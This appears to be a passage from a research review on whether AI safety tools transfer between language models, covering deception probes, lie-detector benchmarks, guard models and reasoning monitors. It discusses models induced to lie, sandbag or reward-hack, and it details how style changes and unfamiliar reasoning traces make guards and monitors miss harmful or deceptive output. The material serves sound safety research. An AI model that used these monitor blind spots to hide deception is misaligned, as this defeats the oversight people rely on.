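This always gives 48 numbers, whatever the model's width. Nyoma rescaled the numbers within each model, then trained a logistic probe on honest answers and lies about 24 facts. To get the lies, the prompt told the model to give a false answer as part of a role-play. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Probes trained on one model and tested on another scored between 0.87 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

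Prompt length could explain some of this, because instructions to lie make a prompt longer. In a related test on capital cities, honest prompts averaged 43 tokens and lying prompts 73. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, probes transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90. But from Qwen to Phi-3, the score dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding. The control therefore makes length an unlikely explanation for the transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, but leaves the claim about Phi-3 unsupported. Even for Qwen and SmolLM2 the control is imperfect, because only the honest prompts contain padding, which adds a new difference that a probe could detect.

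As a second control, Nyoma changed the wording by training probes on role-play lies and testing them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. When the model family also changed between training and testing, the mean AUROC was 0.821. The exact phrasing of the role-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, but both kinds of prompt contain an instruction to say something false. A probe that detected this instruction would pass both tests without detecting deception. A stronger control would include cases where the model is instructed to lie but answers truthfully.

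Alpman and Altun also tested this way of describing activations, using prompt injections worded differently from those in training. The probe's AUROC was 0.43 with similarities to shared prompts, 0.61 when the activations were centered first, and 0.85 with a rotation instead. They found that uncentered similarities can reverse a probe's ranking when the test texts differ from the shared prompts on average. Something similar may have happened with Phi-3, although Nyoma's rescaling should have reduced the problem.

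### Rebuilding lie detectors on each model

Rebuilding a probe for each model avoids the problem of translation, but it doesn't guarantee that a lie detector will work. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. Its seven datasets include insider trading, a bluffing game and denials of knowledge, in which a model falsely says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question. The benchmark's standard probe is trained on pairs in which a model makes the same statement, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. With a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers, such probes did little better than chance on most of the datasets.

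Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt two other detectors on the benchmark's models, using no labeled lies:

- The persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker.
- The knowledge direction compares questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can. The same scripted denial of knowledge follows every question, so the denial is false only for the first group.

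The table gives each detector's mean AUROC over the benchmark datasets available for that model.

| Detector | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.682 | 0.530 | 0.570 | 0.527 |
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.441 | 0.762 | 0.900 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.546 | 0.775 | 0.515 |

The persona direction did well on Llama and Gemma, moderately well on Mistral and worse than chance on Qwen. One possible reason was that Qwen played its characters poorly. A judge model rated only 28 percent of its responses as fully in character, against 68 to 96 percent for the others. Al Zami and colleagues rewrote the instructions and raised this share to 69 percent, but the detector still failed.

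Some of the failure may come from not tuning the choice of layer to each model. Al Zami and colleagues decided in advance to read each model's middle layer. When trained on one dataset and tested on the others, the persona direction scored 0.453 at Qwen's middle layer but 0.852 at a later layer. They found the later layer by looking at the test results, so the higher score is optimistic.

The best layer can also depend on the kind of lie. On Llama, the standard probe at layer 20 scored 0.93 on insider trading and 0.12 on denials of knowledge, while a probe built the same way at layer 40 scored 0.34 and 0.94. Since no single layer suits both datasets even on Llama, a layer setting copied from another model couldn't have suited both either. The layer 40 probe also flagged none of the 139 lies in the denials dataset at the 1 percent threshold, even though it ranked them well.

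### Do scores vary more between models or between datasets?

The answer depends on the detector. The table compares the spread of Llama's results across five datasets with the spread of the four models' averages. It uses Llama because Al Zami and colleagues' study has the most complete results for that model.

| Detector | Lowest and highest of Llama's datasets | Lowest and highest model average |
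|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.12 to 1.00 | 0.527 to 0.682 |
| Persona direction | 0.712 to 0.980 | 0.441 to 0.900 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.641 to 0.906 | 0.515 to 0.825 |

For the standard probe, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of model. The models differed more for the persona direction, even though averaging over several datasets tends to reduce the spread between them.

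However, the persona direction's large spread between models comes mostly from Qwen, and much of Qwen's failure comes from one dataset, denials of knowledge, on which the detector scored 0.912 on Llama and 0.187 on Qwen. The problem arises from a particular combination of model and dataset, so testing many datasets on one model, or many models on one dataset, could miss it.

A probe's scores can also differ widely between datasets when the model stays fixed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then used labeled sandbagging examples to select about 14 directions in the activations. A probe restricted to those directions, but still trained only on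 role-play, reached 0.832 on sandbagging, so the activations contained enough information to do better. The original probe had relied on features of the role-play data that didn't carry over. A developer who saw such a drop on a new model could easily blame the model.

Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 competition, tested detectors on different models and different lies. It used ten hidden datasets from models made to lie by a prompt or fine-tuning, built on Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-3-27B and a Nemotron model. Al Zami and colleagues tried a detector that adds the persona and knowledge scores together. On Liars' Bench, it had beaten a conventional probe at the same layer on all four models, scoring 0.906 against 0.778 on Llama. On the eight competition datasets they could test, the conventional probe did better. It averaged 0.784, which would have placed it 5th of 30, while the combined detector averaged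 0.657 and would have come 16th.

A developer could have compared the two detectors on four models, chosen the one that did better on all four, and still ended up with the one that did worse in the competition. Changing only the data can also reverse which detector does better. On Gemma-3-27B, the combined detector scored higher than the conventional probe on Liars' Bench but lower on a separate set of Gemma's lies (0.625 against 0.932).

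The choice of tokens also mattered in the competition. The combined detector scored 0.657 without the tokens in which a model reasons before answering, which the competition's starter code left out, and 0.758 with them. The winning entry in the track that allowed access to activations prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

### Post-training can weaken a probe

The same recipe for training a probe can work less well on one version of a model than on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts and logical inferences, and tested whether the probes could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. They did this on base models, which have had no post-training, and on the chat models made from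 them.

Probes trained on ordinary falsehoods scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues rebuilt the probes for each version, so the drop did not come from using a base model's probe on a chat model's activations. Post-training had moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods in activation space, which made the probes worse at detecting those lies. A developer who validates this method on a base model would overestimate how well it works on the assistant that people use.

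Training on all kinds of truth and lying together produced a probe that did well on all of them, so the chat models still contained a usable signal. To explain why probes trained on one kind often missed it, Ying and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained on different datasets:

similarity(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)]

Here Σ describes how activations vary and covary in the test data. Unlike an ordinary cosine, which treats every direction equally, this measure gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. It explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. In Al Zami and colleagues' study, the corresponding figures for persona directions were 67 and 41 percent. The measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because it requires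 a probe trained on the new dataset, and a developer who has that probe can use it instead of the original.

### What a probe may really be reading

A probe can succeed on many models without detecting what its developer intended. Developers usually rebuild a probe for each new model by running the same labeled texts through that model. If the positive texts share a distinctive style or vocabulary, every model's activations will reflect it, and the probe will appear to transfer even if that is all it detects.

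Sadhu and colleagues found this problem in probes for regulatory compliance. Each test case combined a rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data, with a description of what a company did. On Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's average AUROC over 20 areas of regulation was 0.952. After they deleted the rule from every text and rebuilt the probe, it was 0.955. Substituting a rule from an unrelated area also made no difference. With only the rule, the AUROC fell to 0.563. The probe was detecting descriptions that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

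They repeated the deletion on four more models, two from Llama and two from Qwen, and it had a negligible effect on all of them. So the method transferred very well, but it produced detectors of suspicious descriptions. A simple classifier that only counts words reached 0.896 on the same cases, which suggests that the label could largely be predicted from vocabulary alone.

To remove this shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two descriptions. Each description breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so neither the rule nor the description alone reveals the answer. For example, keeping records for 400 days violates a rule to delete them within 90 days but satisfies a rule to keep them for at least a year. Existing probes on three models scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on the new cases reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step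 scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task is solvable.

Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar check on lies by comparing false and honest denials with the same wording. On Llama, where both were worded "I do not know the answer", the persona direction's AUROC fell from 0.912 on the full dataset to 0.721. Random directions scored up to 0.733 on the same answers, so the detector had mostly been responding to the words of a denial. The knowledge direction beat random directions on Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840), but only barely on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584). On Gemma it scored 0.585, below the random directions' maximum of 0.622, but that result is inconclusive because the test included only 34 lies.

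## Do monitors and guard models work on text from unfamiliar models?

Monitors and guard models often work on text from unfamiliar models, but some do much worse on particular models, and it is hard to tell how much of the drop in performance comes from overfitting. They are easier to reuse than probes because they need only text, not activations. But a classifier trained on one model's text can learn patterns specific to that model instead of the property it is supposed to detect.

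### How a classifier can learn one model's style

Language models have recognizable ways of writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies which model wrote a text, mostly from word choice and partly from formatting. The classifier was right 59.8 percent of the time even when choosing among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

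If a guard's training data comes from a model that begins almost every refusal with "I'm sorry", the guard can do well on that model by treating any apology as a sign of safety. It may then raise false alarms on a model that refuses bluntly, and miss harmful instructions from a model that apologizes before giving them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example of this sensitivity in *Guarding the Meaning*, where a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

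A further experiment tested whether any of a small Qwen model's rephrasings of a response changed the verdicts of six guard models. Fewer than 1 percent of the responses that a guard had confidently classified as safe flipped to unsafe. With stranger styles, such as legal prose and pirate talk, the share rose from 0.25 to 6.5 percent for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.06 to 18.9 percent for IBM's Granite Guardian.

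Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all rephrasings of a response the same score. Flips became rarer on ordinary rephrasings. In the strange styles, flips from unsafe to safe also became rarer, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common, at 10.0 and 26.9 percent. The training rephrasings all came from one model, so the guards may have adapted partly to its way of rephrasing.

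Even mild changes in writing style can affect a safety judge's verdicts. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of responses could raise by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful ones that a judge missed. Some newer judges are less sensitive. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that tone alone changed at most about 2 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge.

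### Nine guards and ten response models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, made the clearest early measurement of how guards' performance varies with the model that wrote the text. They scored nine guards on responses from ten models to HarmBench jailbreak attempts, with a separate score for each model's responses. The table shows each guard's lowest and highest F1, in percent, with the response model in brackets.

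| Guard model | Source of training responses | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Llama | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) |
| Llama-Guard 2 | Llama | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) |
| Llama-Guard 3 | Llama | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | Mistral | 33.3 (Llama 2) | 83.3 (Starling) |
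| MD-Judge | unspecified | 55.6 (Llama 2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench-Llama | several models | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's responses generalize less well than those trained on responses from many models. The Aegis guards fit this explanation. Their scores vary the most, and they did best on Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, all descendants of Mistral 7B.

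Other results fit it less well. Llama-Guard was trained on Llama responses, yet it did worst on Llama 2. Llama-Guard 3 was also trained on Llama responses, but it did best on Starling and Zephyr, so these two models may be easy for guards in general. Llama-Guard 2's performance varied slightly less than that of either HarmBench classifier, even though its training responses came from a single source.

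Much of the variation could come from differences in how many of each model's responses were harmful. F1 tends to fall when harmful responses are rare, because even a modest false positive rate can then produce more false alarms than correct detections. Eight of the nine guards scored lowest on Llama 2, which would make sense if Llama 2 refused most of the attacks.

A guard's F1 score can fall on a new model's text just because fewer of the responses are harmful, and it falls further if the guard often flags harmless ones. For example, two hypothetical guards might each catch 90 percent of harmful responses, while guard A wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses and guard B flags 40 percent. If 80 of a model's 100 responses are harmful, A gets an F1 of 94 and B gets 90. If only 20 are harmful, A gets 86 and B gets 51. A's score falls by 8 points and B's by 39, even though the model's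 style affects neither guard. WildGuard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive could differ for the same reason.

The samples are also small, with 33 to 69 responses per model. A guard that caught six harmful responses and made five errors would get an F1 of 70.6, which is HarmBench-Llama's score on Llama 2. Catching one more harmful response instead of missing it would raise that F1 to 77.8. HarmBench-Llama also had an advantage because its developers validated it on this same collection of responses during training.

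Liu and colleagues mainly studied calibration. Expected calibration error groups a guard's verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct verdicts. Llama-Guard's error ranged from 10.5 percent on Llama 2 to 49.4 percent on Solar, so its calibration was best on Llama 2, where its F1 was worst. That would be expected if most of Llama 2's responses were refusals that the guard confidently and correctly called safe, but not if Llama 2's style confused the guard. The calibration figures are also noisy, because the calculation divides each small sample into 15 confidence ranges.

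These results show that a guard's score on one model's text doesn't reliably predict its score on another's. Training data from a narrow source could be the cause, but the results don't establish this because the guards also differ in their base models, definitions of harm and amount of training data.

### Tests with equal shares of harmful text

Two later studies avoid the problem of unequal shares of harmful and harmless responses. One, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compares four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench-Llama, with human labels on responses from four newer models. Its main comparison uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. When the attacker simply asked for harmful content, HarmBench-Llama was right 45 percent of the time on responses from Llama-3.1-8B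 and 58 percent on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

With an average of about 137 responses per combination, a gap of 13 points is roughly twice its standard error, so chance may explain part of it. The low accuracy is easier to explain, because people labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left harmless responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The judges are therefore probably much more accurate in ordinary use. Still, a better threshold would not fully solve the problem, since on Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

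*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on both the answers and the written reasoning of commercial models. About half of the texts were unsafe. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Guard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Grok 3, answers | Grok 3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
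| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 56.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 | 23.0 | 34.9 | 18.9 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 | 21.4 | 65.3 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 | 3.5 | 43.6 | 37.1 | 57.9 | 52.3 |

When half of the texts are unsafe, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7. Only WildGuard beat that, and only on Grok 3's answers. In Liu and colleagues' test on ten older models, WildGuard's scores had varied the least and never fell below 80. That consistency did not carry over to this test.

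Guards also differ in which model's answers they classify best. Llama Guard 4 did about equally well on Claude's and Grok's answers, while OpenAI Moderation's F1 was more than twice as high on Grok's. Differences in the share of unsafe text can't explain such gaps, because the shares were equal, but causes other than overfitting still could. Claude's unsafe answers may be milder and so harder to recognize, whatever their style. The guards' definitions of harm may also differ from the human labelers'.

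*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often guard models change their verdicts, not whether the verdicts are correct. Five guards judged each response twice, once with the user's question alone and once with harmless retrieved documents added to it. The documents changed 8.4 percent of verdicts on average. The effect varied by guard and by which of eight models had written the response, so a guard's stability on one model's responses is weak evidence about its stability on another's.

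### Monitors of reasoning and agents

A more recent test of monitors gives a better picture of transfer. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to read a model's reasoning and a description of a behavior, then decide whether the behavior occurs. The description can be specific, such as whether a hint from an authority pushed the model toward answer B, or general, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure. The training data contained 8,796 reasoning traces, and the sources the paper lists for them are all DeepSeek models.

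Yan and colleagues scored the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it flags by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that gets 80 percent of each right scores 64 out of 100, and a coin flip scores 25. Unlike F1, this score doesn't depend on how common the behavior is. They then ran the monitor, with its threshold unchanged, on traces from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, neither of which had contributed to its training. The table shows the scores with specific descriptions.

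| Behavior | Familiar models | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a given reasoning method | 65.5 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Uses a given skill | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Follows instructions | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |

Seven of the eight scores on unfamiliar models were higher than the familiar score or within 3 points of it. The exception was instruction following on GLM, where the monitor's score fell by more than half. General descriptions gave a similar pattern, including the large drop on GLM.

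The instruction-following task may be unusually sensitive to which model wrote the reasoning. The correct label depends on whether the final response follows every instruction, but the monitor is given only the reasoning. If GLM's reasoning reveals less about its final response, any monitor would do worse. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which received the same information and no special training, scored 35.8 on the GLM traces, so they contain a usable signal. OwlSight may have learned signs of compliance that are specific to DeepSeek's reasoning, or its old threshold may need retuning for GLM's traces.

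Monitors with no special training also scored very differently depending on which model produced the traces. On sycophancy, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.9 on the familiar traces, 4.8 on Kimi's and 20.7 on GLM's, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.1, 77.8 and 82.7. Neither monitor had learned the task from any particular model's traces, so a large difference in scores between models isn't enough to show that a monitor has overfitted.

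The transfer test covered only four of OwlSight's eleven behaviors and left out deception, sabotage and reward hacking. The main evaluation adds some evidence because a few of its traces came from models outside the training data. OwlSight scored 96.8 at detecting deliberate underperformance by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 18.0 at detecting reward hacking, where most of the listed models were also Claude models. There are no matching scores on DeepSeek traces, so the low score could be due to the unfamiliar models or the difficulty of the task.

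*Divergent Paths* (2026) more directly isolates the effect of which models supply the training data. Its classifier predicts from the record of an agent's actions whether the agent will succeed. Every model attempted the same tasks, so adding a model to the training data added no new tasks. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.86 on familiar models. On a held-out model, it was 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the loss relative to familiar models shrank from 18 to 7 percent. The second model may also have added examples, which could explain part of the improvement.

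The classifier did worse on new tasks than on new models. On benchmarks absent from training, it did no better than a version without the training, no matter how many models had contributed data. The study concerns success and failure, so its figures may not apply to detecting misbehavior. But they suggest that a monitor can lose a moderate amount of accuracy on a new model and nearly all the benefit of its training on a new kind of task.

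### New versions of a familiar model

A successor to a familiar model is also unfamiliar, even if it has the same name and developer. Developers often change the training data and post-training between versions, and both can change how a model refuses, hedges and reasons. Even models from one generation write differently enough that four sizes of Qwen 2.5 can be told apart. Llama-Guard's low F1 on Llama 2 also suggests that a shared developer doesn't guarantee good results, although the small number of harmful responses may explain that score.

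The largest change may come when a new version starts to write out its reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final responses, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of both with their refusals suppressed. Fourteen of the guards did best on prompts, less well on final responses and worst on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4 percent on prompts to 69.9 on responses and 59.6 on reasoning. Other guards lost much less. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, for example, scored 88.3, 86.1 and 84.3.

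Reasoning traces are harder for many guards to classify because most guards were trained on prompts and answers. A trace is longer, and it can describe a harmful method before the model refuses. A guard that judges the trace by its safe conclusion will miss the harmful part. Training on reasoning helps, and the benefit seems to extend to new models. Li and colleagues trained a monitor on traces from four open models and tested it on traces from those models and four commercial ones. It reached an F1 of 91.8 percent on a test set in which nearly three quarters of the examples involved new models or new sources of prompts. But the training and test labels used the same definition of harm, which gave the monitor an advantage over older guards.

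A successor might also reason more briefly or leave fewer clues. Yan and colleagues imitated both changes by rewriting the traces in their main evaluation. Removing redundant reasoning lowered OwlSight's average score with specific descriptions from 69.6 to 65.5, and weakening the clues lowered it to 63.5. With general descriptions, the same changes lowered the score from 66.8 to 60.8 and 56.4, respectively. The monitor kept most of its accuracy, but the rewriting preserved the original answers and overall line of reasoning. A successor may reason quite differently, or it may have learned during training to leave out the clues that the monitor relies on.

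## Which properties of a tool predict whether it will transfer?

A finished tool's ability to run on another model at all depends largely on whether it acts on text or on activations. How well it works there depends more on how sensitive its settings are and how similarly the two models behave. The evidence for other predictors comes mostly from a few cases, and whether the models share a provider or an architecture has predicted little.

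### Text or activations

Every chat model reads and writes text, but each has its own system of activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with two simple networks that always give the same output. The first computes w · h, where h is its list of activations and w contains the weights of its final step. The second stores the same information as Q⁻¹h, where Q is a rotation, and uses the weights Qᵀw. The outputs match because (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹h) = w · h.

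Any change to the input text therefore affects both networks equally. Adding a vector v to the activations changes the first network's output by w · v and the second's by w · Qv. If v points along w and Q is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to be negative as positive, and it is typically 1/√H as large as the first, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that is about 1.6 percent.

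Experiments on real models partly support this. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) added a vector that reduces refusals in LLaDA-8B to Llama-3-8B, where it made no measurable difference. Within LLaDA, vectors built from English prompts worked on Chinese ones and vice versa, so changing the model weakened the effect far more than changing the language. However, *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety vectors between a 14-billion-parameter model and its 32-billion-parameter variant, and the swapped vectors still improved safety. Closely related models may have more similar activations than a random rotation would suggest.

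Output probabilities are more specific to a model than text but less so than activations. Every model produces them, but over its own vocabulary of tokens. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a detector that uses the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of an added suffix to identify attempts to extract a system prompt. Without retraining or recalibration, the detector transferred well between several sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and it stayed useful for many pairs of models from different families.

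Among tools that use activations, those that only read them may transfer more easily than those that change them. Nyoma's deception probe scored well across three model families, but adding its direction to an honest run never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts. Alpman and Altun limited their study to reading because early attempts to write translated activations back into a model failed the criteria they had set in advance. The refusal vectors that Armstrong and colleagues translated with almost no loss are a clear exception.

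A tool that uses only text is easy to move between models, but it is not necessarily accurate. Alpman and Altun compared probes they had moved between models with two classifiers that use only the prompt, one based on word frequencies and one on a small text-embedding model. The classifiers give a prompt the same score whichever model will answer it, so they transfer perfectly. On unsafe prompts from a collection the classifiers had not been trained on, they reached AUROCs of only 0.59 and 0.73, compared with 0.97 for the moved probe. Adding 100 harmless words to prompts cut the embedding classifier's recall by 84 percentage points and the probe's by 3.

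### Sensitive settings

A tool with many sensitive settings should lose more performance on a new model, because each setting can add to the tuning gap. If a setting's best value is s_d on the development model and s_t on the target model, it adds roughly c(s_d − s_t)² to the gap when the two values are close, where c measures how sharply performance falls away from the best value. For example, if using a layer one away from the best lowers the score by 1 point, using a layer four away lowers it by about 16.

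Alpman and Altun tested this most directly by varying a probe setting, γ. When γ is near 0, the probe corrects for how much activations vary, which gives large weights to those that vary little. When γ is 1, the probe is the plain mean difference, which has no such setting to tune. The table shows AUROC for truthfulness.

| γ | On the model that the probe came from | After moving to another model |
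|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.824 |

A developer who tuned γ on one model would choose 0.9, which beats the plain mean difference by about 0.06 on that model but does slightly worse on others. More training data can make this overfitting worse. With γ at 0.1, a larger training set raised the AUROC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62.

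The plain mean difference transferred best on all four main tasks, but logistic regression did better on prompt injections worded differently from those in training (0.835 against 0.781). The number of settings may not be the cause of the pattern. Directions in which activations vary a lot correspond better between models than directions in which they vary little, and raising γ shifts weight toward the high-variance directions. A probe with many settings might therefore transfer well if it avoided the low-variance ones.

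The evidence on steering and safety training comes from separate cases. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer in each model where a probe best predicted harmful tool use. That layer was 81 percent of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but 98 percent of the way through the 70B version. In Ministral, it was relatively earlier in the larger model, at 50 percent in the 14B compared with 62 percent in the 8B. Copying the relative depth from one model to another can therefore miss the best layer, even within a family.

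*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a more severe failure with a training defense called CRL. With the default settings in CRL's released code, Mistral-7B's answers to harmless prompts collapsed completely. The settings published in the CRL paper avoided the collapse, so a developer who tried only the code's defaults could have wrongly concluded that CRL doesn't work on Mistral.

Some methods replace a fixed setting with a rule that adapts to the model. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defense against attempts to remove a model's refusals. Its training stops when no layer exceeds a threshold, so the number of steps can differ between models. This avoids fixing the number of steps in advance, but the configurations that performed well still differed by base model.

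A tool with low sensitivity to its settings can still fail to transfer. Sensitivity predicts the tuning gap, but a method such as DoLa can have a large method gap whatever its settings.

The best setting can also depend more on the data than on the model. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts in one collection, then applied it to another. In the second collection, a probe moved from another model flagged 31 percent of harmless prompts and the target model's own probe flagged 27 percent, so most of the excess false alarms would have occurred without any change of model.

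### Assumptions that developers can check first

Many tools rely on an assumption about how a model works internally, and checking that assumption on a new model can take much less work than testing the whole tool. DoLa, for example, relies on the assumption that correct answers become more probable relative to wrong ones in the later layers. A developer can check this by plotting the probabilities of correct and wrong answers at each layer for a sample of questions. When Da Silva and colleagues did this, both probabilities rose at the same layer, which suggests that the contrast with an early layer carries little information.

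The same plot can show that a model works unusually. In Gemma 2 9B, unlike in the other models, the most likely word already had a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Any method that assumes early predictions are tentative guesses would be unsafe to reuse on that model without further study.

Other tools have assumptions that are just as easy to check. For steering vectors, a developer could use Braun and colleagues' agreement measure. Wen and colleagues could have measured Claude Sonnet 4's untrained preferences before starting the full training run.

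These checks are promising, but researchers have mostly used them to explain results they already had. To test a check, they would need to run it on many models and predict which ones the tool will work on before trying the tool. The check would have to predict the tool's successes as well as its failures, and nobody has explained why DoLa works on Llama 1.

A tool may still transfer even if a check shows that one of its assumptions is false, because some methods have a setting, such as the number of attention heads used to build a function vector, that can compensate.

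### Training data from several models

A tool trained on data from several models should depend less on any single model, because patterns the models share are more useful to it than patterns found in only one.

Alpman and Altun translated probes from several model families, excluding the target model's own, into the target model and averaged them. On three of the four main tasks, averaging closed 38 to 46 percent of the gap between a single translated probe and the target's own probe. The absolute gains were only 0.006 to 0.018 AUROC because single probes already transferred well.

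Adding a second family raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.011, more than adding a third, which raised it by at most 0.0036. Simple averaging would produce such diminishing returns. If each family contributes an independent error with variance σ², averaging n families leaves a variance of σ²/n, so the second family removes half of the original variance and the third removes only another sixth.

Averaging can also help just by reducing random noise in each probe. Alpman and Altun checked for this by comparing probes trained on separate halves of the data. Averaging across families hardly changed how reliable the probes were, but it brought them closer to the target's own probe. This supports the idea that averaging cancels out the peculiarities of different models.

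Noise is harder to rule out for Mohammad and colleagues' detector of unfaithful reasoning. Training on three or four models reduced the drop in its AUROC on new models from 0.18 to 0.14. But more than 80 percent of the instability in detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, and four combined runs of a simpler detector scored 0.71 on their main robustness measure, against 0.72 for their method. Showing that the extra models made the difference requires several runs of both one-model and four-model training.

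The evidence from tools that read text is similar. Training the classifier in *Divergent Paths* on a second model recovered more than half of the performance it had lost on a held-out model. The comparison of nine guard models gives weaker support. None of these tests covers defensive prompts or safety training.

Varied texts, like varied models, can help a tool transfer. Alpman and Altun usually used 600 encyclopedia-style sentences to translate probes. A mix of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text of the same size raised the mean-difference probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompt injections by about 0.1. The mix also outperformed 5,000 encyclopedia-style sentences.

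### Similarity between the two models

A tool that works on one model should also work on another that responds similarly. In the only large direct test, a study of 82 models by Helm and colleagues, example refusals helped less as the behavioral distance between the development and target models grew. The study covered only one type of defense, so it doesn't show whether behavioral distance also predicts the transfer of probes or training methods.

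A smaller result within single models is consistent with this. Tan and colleagues built steering vectors under one set of instructions and used them under another. The vectors tended to keep more of their effect when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets. But the correlation between the difference in behavior and the share of the effect that remained was only −0.26 for Llama 2 and −0.46 for Qwen 1.5, so similar behavior was a weak predictor.

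Research on jailbreaks supports both this predictor and the distinction between text and activations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that attacks transfer better between models with similar representations, and that making the representations more similar increases transfer. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on activations transfer only when the models' representations align.

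Overall similarity between activations can be a misleading measure of whether a safety tool will transfer, as Alpman and Altun found with flexible maps. One type of map shrank the least variable quarter of directions, measured on ordinary text, 7.1 times more strongly than the most variable quarter. About 40 percent of the math probes' weight lay outside the most variable quarter.

As with steering vectors, two probes for the same property can point in different directions. On math problems, the moved probe and the target's own probe had a cosine of about 0.13, yet the moved probe kept about 95 percent of its above-chance performance. A list of activations contains thousands of numbers, so many directions can separate the same two groups of texts.

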